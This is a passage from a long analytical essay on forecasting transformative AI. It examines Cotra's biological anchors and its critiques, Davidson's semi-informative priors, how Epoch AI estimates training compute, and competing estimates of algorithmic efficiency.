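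Correcting the error in algorithmic progress is enough by itself to halve the wait. With Cotra's rates for prices and spending, and algorithms improving by 30% a year, closing a compute gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 26 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead, as Epoch AI estimates, it takes 13 years.

If training needs a thousand times more computation than expected, the date moves back by only about eight years at Cotra's growth rates and three at the measured ones. The delay is longer in Cotra's full model, where prices eventually stop falling and spending stops growing, so the most expensive anchors may never become affordable.

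Crox found that faster growth alone moves the takeoff model's date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which he calls the more debatable of his two changes. He based the cut on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Alexander therefore gives the growth rates too much credit when he says the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers and concludes that one badly estimated parameter can spoil a forecast that gets almost everything else right. The date still depends on the training requirement, which remains a guess.

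### Fixed inputs and a very wide target

Four years before Alexander's essay, Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that Cotra had given the training requirement a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but had used single numbers for the growth rates of prices, algorithms and spending. Her final range of dates was therefore too narrow, because it left out uncertainty about those three inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the same criticism and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

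Cotra had warned that these numbers were much more tentative than her anchors. She published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, and a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own numbers. But the headline probabilities don't include this uncertainty.

Barnett expected the correction to push the dates later. He thought Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic because one analysis had found prices halving only every 3.5 years over the previous decade. Cotra answered that faster progress had lasted much longer than the recent slowdown and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology, so she chose a rate in between. Barnett put the chance of a lasting return to faster progress at only 20%.

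So far Cotra's number has held up better. Crox uses Epoch AI's estimates that AI hardware delivers 35% to 60% more computation per dollar each year, so the price of computation halves in about 1.5 to 2.3 years. A reader of Barnett's post had suggested that chips specialised for AI would improve faster than computing in general. Another noted that more uncertainty would also raise the probability of very early dates. Barnett was right that the inputs needed distributions, but since then the errors have mostly been in the opposite direction from the one he expected. However, his doubts about hardware covered the next 50 years, and only a few of those have passed.

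He also questioned how much anyone could learn from so wide a distribution, which gives some probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Before reading the report, he had thought that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he didn't substantially change his mind.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that it is valuable for putting limits on the date rather than for finding the exact year. Barnett accepts that the report is a good answer to people who think AI is centuries away, but objects that the later limit depends on the hardware forecast. Under Cotra's conservative assumptions, the world doesn't get close to affording the compute that the evolution anchor requires this century.

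### Whether to average the anchors

The economist David Roodman objected to averaging the anchors. In his review, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he says that the anchors contradict one another although they are supposed to measure the same thing. He argues that several uncertain measurements of one quantity should be combined by multiplying their distributions, which favours values that are plausible under all of them.

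The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor's estimate is centered on 10³¹ FLOP and another's on 10³⁸, with equal and fairly narrow uncertainty around each. Cotra's average has two peaks, one at each value. Multiplying the distributions gives a single peak at about 3 × 10³⁴, a value that is unlikely under either anchor.

Several commenters replied that the anchors describe different ways training might work, and are not measurements of the same thing. If a horizon of seconds is enough for the first transformative model, a horizon of years is unnecessary, and there is no particular reason to think a value halfway between them is right. Given how Cotra defines her hypotheses, however, averaging is the correct method.

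Roodman also proposed a single framework with two levels of training. A single network or animal learns in the inner level, while researchers try different designs in the outer level, as evolution did. Each trial in the outer level may require a whole training run. Cotra's lifetime anchor covers only the inner level, while her evolution anchor covers both. A forecaster using Roodman's framework would have to estimate how much of evolution's search researchers still have to repeat, instead of giving 5% weight to the lifetime anchor at one extreme and 10% to the evolution anchor at the other.

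### The premise of 2020 algorithms

Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, although nobody expects developers to build one that way. She treats this as a baseline that falls every year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI describes training one big model as a brute-force route to transformative AI. The date at which it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives, because developers may find another route sooner. For this reason, Cotra thought her model gave too little probability to transformative AI in the long run. She also thought it gave too much in the short run, because regulation or an unforeseen obstacle might cause delays.

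Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky responds that most of the critique concerns assumptions about AI development that Cotra explicitly didn't make. She did distinguish gradual improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible.

But Cotra's single rate of algorithmic progress describes gradual improvements much better than changes in the kind of training. She notes that techniques for shortening the horizon would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and that a more accurate model would shift weight towards short horizons over time. Moving from a medium to a short horizon reduces the training compute needed by about three orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, gradual progress takes 25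 years to achieve the same reduction.

A reader who reviewed the work under *Draft report on AI timelines* thought the framework was flexible enough to handle such objections. Someone who believes data is the real obstacle can raise the training requirement and replace the rate of algorithmic progress with the rate at which data collection improves. This is true, but the new numbers would have to come from a source other than the biological comparisons.

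### Counting failed attempts

Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors avoids the need for a target. It treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed trials, each of which might have produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. In the simplest version, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

1 / (n + 1/p)

Here n is the number of failures so far, and p is the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first trial. If each calendar year is a trial and p is 1/300, then after 65 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 365, and the chance within 15 years is about 4%.

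Counting trials by calendar year leaves out how much work people do each year, so Davidson also counts them by research effort and by compute. In the compute version, each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run is a trial, so a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. If training compute quadruples in a year, that year counts as 139 trials instead of one, and a forecaster should expect AGI sooner, if it comes at all.

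Averaging over several versions, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Cotra's best guess for transformative AI by the same year was about 18%, at the top of his range. The two methods are not fully independent. The compute version of Davidson's method needs a probability that each 1% increase in compute produces AGI. One of his ways of setting it is to estimate how likely AGI would be once a training run matched a biological quantity, such as the computation done by evolution.

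## Counting training compute: Epoch AI and its data

Cotra's forecast and the compute version of Davidson's both depend on how much computation the largest training runs use and how fast that amount grows. Developers rarely publish the amount, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI maintains the best-known collection of these estimates, and many later forecasts take their growth rates from it.

### Two estimates for one model

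Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. If the developer has disclosed the size of the model and the amount of training text, an outsider can count the operations, usually with the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for these only the active parameters count. The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

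Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into the training calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports.

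For the hardware method, Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged copy of the model with Meta's description attached, gives a training time of 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100. Meta used up to 16,384 of these chips, which would make about 78 days. NVIDIA puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the number format Meta used, and Meta reports 41% utilisation for the main setup on that many chips. So:

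30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost a fifth more than the first estimate. About half the gap comes from the part of the calculation that the rule of six leaves out. NVIDIA's figure for this model works out at 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole run, whereas the rule gives 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The rest may be time that the chips lost to breakdowns, since Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. Utilisation also fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on longer documents.

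An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would have estimated the training compute nearly as well. Assuming utilisation of 30% to 50% gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Guessing the wrong number format would cause a larger error, because an H100 runs twice as fast in a less precise format.

The assumptions have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) says that its researchers often assumed 10% utilisation and sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of publication. For Llama, assuming 10% would give less than a third of the true compute. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a guide by the same group (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), recommended 30% for large language models.

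### When a company discloses nothing

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three grades. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is graded speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware.

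A factor of 31 either way is a range of almost a thousandfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is about two years of growth, so no one can tell from a speculative estimate whether a company was on the trend, two years ahead of it or two years behind. Random errors partly cancel when someone fits a trend through many models, but errors don't cancel if the leading companies all stop disclosing at the same time and the estimators make the same assumption about each one.

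If even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the secret model's score. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same FLOP, so the estimate for its model comes out too high. In Davidson's terms, the hardware figure then includes some of the software factor. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

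People sometimes dispute the figures that developers disclose. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of Llama's total, and on weaker chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt these numbers, but it attributes V3's performance partly to real improvements in method.

### Three eras of training compute

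Epoch AI's best-known result is older than the organisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They chose systems that had a major historical influence, significantly improved on earlier results or had more than 1,000 citations, and they counted only the final training run, because researchers generally don't report the experiments before it. They found three trends:

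| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

The first trend roughly matches Moore's law. The third starts with AlphaGo, when large companies began training models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models on the ordinary trend.

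This third trend helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from about 15 systems, beginning with ordinary models and ending with AlphaGo Zero. That sample included the jump from one trend to the other, which made growth look very fast. Alex Lyzhov then added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 in 2020 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Growth looks slow in that comparison because it starts after the jump.

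But the third trend is also the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose its models by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted their choice. They said they weren't confident in the distinction and suspected that the trend's slower growth might be noise. Their caution was justified, because Epoch AI now finds that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Over four years, that rate multiplies compute by about 600, while the third trend's doubling time of 9.9 months multiplies it by about 29.

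### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated on 5 November 2026, gives these rates:

- Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold.
- AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023, after inflation.
- The cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year.

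The last two rates multiply to 5.2, which is close to the measured growth in compute, as Davidson's equation implies it should be. The agreement is partly luck, because the rates don't all cover the same years. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Spending also contributed heavily in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1-fold, between 2009 and 2022.

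Hardware performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The resulting rate of improvement is faster than Cotra assumed, but most of it comes from one new generation of chips, so it wouldn't be safe to extrapolate it over decades.

Two other trends may slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and expects this to stop at about nine months, probably around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Without longer runs, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold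 a year, slower than during a surge in 2023. At that rate, once runs stop getting longer, 5-fold growth would require the largest run's share of new capacity to double every year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects its main trends to continue through 2030.

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although Elon Musk's company xAI had released the model a year earlier. If the trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with about five times as much compute by then. Either nobody did, or nobody disclosed enough for an estimate. Both are plausible, since companies have become more secretive and some have moved compute to other uses. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

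### How Epoch AI began

Jaime Sevilla founded Epoch in April 2022 with his five co-authors on the 2022 paper (Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos) and the software engineer Edu Roldán. Open Philanthropy, which had already funded Sevilla while he worked on the paper, gave Epoch $1.96 million under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, acted as Epoch's legal and financial host.

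The new organisation wanted to find out when and how transformative AI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* described plans to collect data on past trends and build forecasting models. The data would supply numbers for the models, and the models would show which trends most needed measuring.

Cotra's report had already given such a list: hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In 2021, Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* called for more research on algorithmic progress. Ho then wrote guides to Cotra's report and to Davidson's semi-informative priors. Epoch AI has since published estimates for all three of Cotra's inputs, and databases of models, chips and data centres. It has also made its own forecasts, including the Direct Approach, which replaces Cotra's brain comparisons with scaling laws.

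Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has remained the main funder. The grants listed in two versions of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* total about $48 million, almost half of it from a single grant in October 2026. Among other donors, Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose own forecasts rely on effective compute, gave $200,000 for a new benchmark.

### Who uses the numbers

Researchers at AI companies build on Epoch AI's figures. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, cite Epoch AI or its researchers for the stock of compute, the growth of the largest training runs and much of the evidence on efficiency. They multiply annual growth of 1.5-fold in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, and round the product, 11.25, down to 10. They extend this trend for ten years, which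 gives a 10-billion-fold increase. If the true rate were 8-fold, the increase would be about a tenth as large.

Epoch AI's clearest link to governments is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Ho represented Epoch AI in the writing group for the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and Sevilla was an informal reviewer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, featured the 2022 paper soon after it appeared. On its website, Epoch AI advertises that leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind and "governments worldwide" trust its work, without naming the governments.

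### A small circle of people and funders

Many of the main estimates, models and reviews come from people who know one another and share a funder. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Davidson and also funded Epoch AI, which measured the inputs to their models. Davidson advised Epoch AI when it started, and Cotra gave detailed feedback on Ho's guide to her report. Davidson and Ho were later in the same writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Sevilla and Hobbhahn, another of Epoch AI's founders, were informal reviewers.

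Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though none of this shows that any number is wrong. If a forecast, a dataset and a government-backed review all give similar growth rates, they may be repeating one estimate. They could also all omit an input that nobody in the group had thought to track, and a shared decision about what to measure is harder to notice than an error in arithmetic.

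Some evidence counts against a bias towards dramatic results. The group's first major finding was that compute had been growing more slowly than OpenAI claimed, and Hobbhahn publicly criticised Cotra's treatment of growth rates. The 2022 dataset is also public, and anyone can repeat the Llama calculation with figures from Meta and NVIDIA.

Outsiders have studied the same trends. Neil Thompson, who leads the research group MIT FutureTech, argued with colleagues in 2020 that the growth in deep learning's use of compute was economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser reached a similar conclusion in 2022 and thought a slowdown might already have begun. By Epoch AI's count, the compute used to train the top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The limits these researchers described may still matter, but they didn't slow growth as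 early as Lohn and Musser suspected. Outside work can also rely on bad figures, as Lohn and Musser's extrapolation did by starting from OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months.

More recent work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT gives some independent support for the efficiency estimates. Genewein and colleagues report that it found the cost of running open models improving about 3-fold a year once other causes are set aside, similar to the lower estimates for training. But running and training costs are different quantities, and MIT FutureTech isn't entirely separate from Epoch AI. Thompson was one of Epoch AI's first advisers, and Besiroglu had worked at MIT's Future Tech Lab.

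The dependence on a few estimators is greatest for models whose developers disclose nothing, because outsiders have little to check. *Please Report Your Compute*, in which Epoch AI introduces an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, asks developers to publish their compute use routinely. That would let anyone test Epoch AI's estimates and make it easier to tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms.

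## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's figures for chips and spending cover two of the three factors in Davidson's equation. To measure the third, software, researchers choose a level of performance that a model has already reached and track how much training compute later developers need to match it. Better training data and better algorithms both lower the compute needed, and most estimates for language models can't separate the two effects.

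Studies often give their result as a halving time. To turn it into a yearly factor:

Yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 16 months means a 1.7-fold gain each year, 9 months means 2.5-fold and 8 months means 2.8-fold. Over ten years, an 8-month halving time cuts the compute needed about 33,000-fold, compared with 180-fold at 16 months.

### Retraining old image classifiers

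*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is the source of the 16-month halving time that Cotra lengthened for her forecast. It uses the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose first five guesses include the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures, as its benchmark. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and recorded how much compute each had used when it reached that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

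EfficientNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass used half as much compute. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each used 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet's, so it reduced total training compute only about fourfold.

The result depends on some fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how the size of the adjustments shrank during training often made a newer network look two to four times more efficient, with no real effect on its final accuracy. The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months.

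Hernandez and Brown also used the term effective compute for the compute it would have taken to match 2018 results by scaling up 2012 models. OpenAI had found that physical compute grew 300,000-fold over those years. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute.

They thought 25 was probably too low, because their method starts measuring only after somebody has reached the chosen level of performance, so it misses the advances that made that level reachable. Scaling up an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo at Go might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and a measurement that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that saving.

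### From one threshold to a fitted curve

When Hernandez and Brown repeated the measurement at a higher level of accuracy, they got almost the same halving time, 17 months. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the measured rate could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy level chosen. An old network needs only a little more compute to reach an easy level, so new methods seem to save little there, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

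"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" used results from all accuracy levels at once. It collected published results for ImageNet networks and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. It excluded later re-creations of old networks because they can benefit unnoticed from newer software. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold a year.

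Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text, and their result of roughly 3-fold a year became the standard figure. They began with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a limited model and limited text, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and tokens become more useful over time:

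L = E + A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, while g and h are the yearly growth rates of efficiency for parameters and for data. In this augmented scaling law, a later model behaves as though it were bigger and had read more text than it really had. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add:

Halving time in years = 0.693 / (g + h)

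If parameters became twice as useful every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

To fit the formula, the researchers collected the loss, size, amount of training text and publication date of about 231 models tested on WikiText or Penn Treebank, which are long-used collections of text. They then looked for the values of A, B, α, β, g and h that best reproduced the losses. A and B could differ between benchmarks, but the exponents and growth rates had to be the same for all. They set E to zero because their data couldn't determine it. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit.

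Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2-fold to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study. Pooling the ten best versions hardly changes the middle estimate but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, and the lower end would mean a 256-fold gain every year.

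Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, on top of roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison within their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

### The estimates of 2025

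Later researchers have either fitted a statistical model, as Ho and colleagues did, or used the simpler method of drawing a line through the models that used the least training compute. For the simpler method, a researcher picks a capability level and lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. The researcher then plots those models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of progress.

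Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that uses Scher's own weights. Considering other evidence too, he expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

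As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher, which implies that training efficiency improved about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks. Generating that extra text takes compute, which offsets some of the saving in training.

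Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the statistical route. Because individual benchmarks soon become too easy, they used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, four from each of the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The average k was 0.168. Fixing k at this value gives b for every leading model, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

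That result depends heavily on twelve models. The estimate is 4-fold with Llama 2 alone and 20-fold with Llama 3.1 alone. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In families of models trained in the same way, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Among leading models, the horizon had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Compute alone would have had to grow nearly 14-fold a year to produce that increase. If physical compute grew about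 4-fold a year, better methods supplied the remaining 3.4-fold, close to the paper's own figure of 3.5-fold.

| Estimate | Measure of ability | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), as a check | Same scale | Lines | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
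| Scher, for MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | Lines | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around his overall guess of 20× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Scher's is an 80% interval around a personal judgement, while the range for Ho and colleagues' lines runs from the lowest result to the highest.

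In Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he said his answer might change from day to day. He was more confident that the gain is several-fold a year, because estimates from quite different methods are all consistent with that. He also pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

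### The cost of running a model

All these estimates concern training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They then fitted the resulting price against score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

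Some of that fall had nothing to do with algorithms. To limit the effect of shrinking profit margins, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, the remaining fall was about 3-fold a year.

The price fell much faster for better models. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, there were too few data points to show whether there was any progress.

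The costs of training and running a model can even move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, which makes training more expensive and the finished model cheaper to run.

### Why the figures differ so much

A handful of models can determine a whole estimate. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that one of Scher's lines falls 30,000-fold a year. It also notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

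The compute figures are often guesses too, and drawing lines makes this worse because the method selects the model with the least estimated compute at each level, which tends to be one whose compute has been underestimated. Models whose developers disclose too little are left out. If an efficient model was the first to reach some level but its compute is secret, the line may start from a less efficient model and fall too steeply. Most of the data also leave out post-training compute, so a model that improved through post-training appears to have improved without using more compute.

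Benchmarks also make efficiency gains hard to measure. AlexNet's ImageNet score was a usable measure for seven years, but most recent benchmarks saturate within a year or two, with leading models scoring too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. Developers of newer models have also had more time to tune them for well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. A small new model may therefore match an older one on the benchmark but not in actual work. Ho thought this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

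A more serious problem is that the augmented scaling law treats every laboratory as having equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ, and that they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those laboratories use less data because they can outperform others without it. In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate for a true gain of 45% a year was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

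Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, but Whitfill found a hint that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. They calculated the growth rate of data efficiency by dividing the yearly effect of better methods by β, so a β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, it would fall from 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold.

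That is probably too harsh. Ho and colleagues set E to zero, and a curve that has to fall towards zero needs a smaller exponent than one that levels off. But leaving out E should shrink the measured effects of both time and data, so the ratio between them, which determines the halving time, should change much less. Ho and colleagues say that including E made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho has conceded that the criticism could be devastating.

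*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) dropped the assumption of equal methods and estimated each major developer's efficiency separately, using the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimated that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

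After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found 7.5-fold progress shared by the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year, close to the lower estimates of 2025. This result only partly addresses Whitfill's point, because a single efficiency level for each company can't reflect that one company's methods may improve faster than its rivals'.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

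Researchers also use "algorithmic progress" for two different things. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls after somebody has reached that level. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute. Davidson's equation requires the frontier rate because the equation describes the world's largest training run. Measuring that rate directly would mean training an old design at today's scale, which would be very expensive and produce an inferior model, so researchers have to extrapolate.

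Scher's estimates are explicitly about catching up, and followers have several advantages. They know the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, lets the small model benefit from compute that its own total doesn't include. Followers can therefore reach an existing level with less compute, but the leader has no better model to learn from. Catch-up progress isn't always faster, though. Hernandez and Brown argued that efficiency may improve most before anyone first reaches a level, and catch-up measurements only begin after that.

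Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over about two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, however, they attributed most of the performance to compute. Its share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their latest.

The frontier result depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. In the data, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. If the true figure is lower, more of the improvement would be due to better methods rather than compute.

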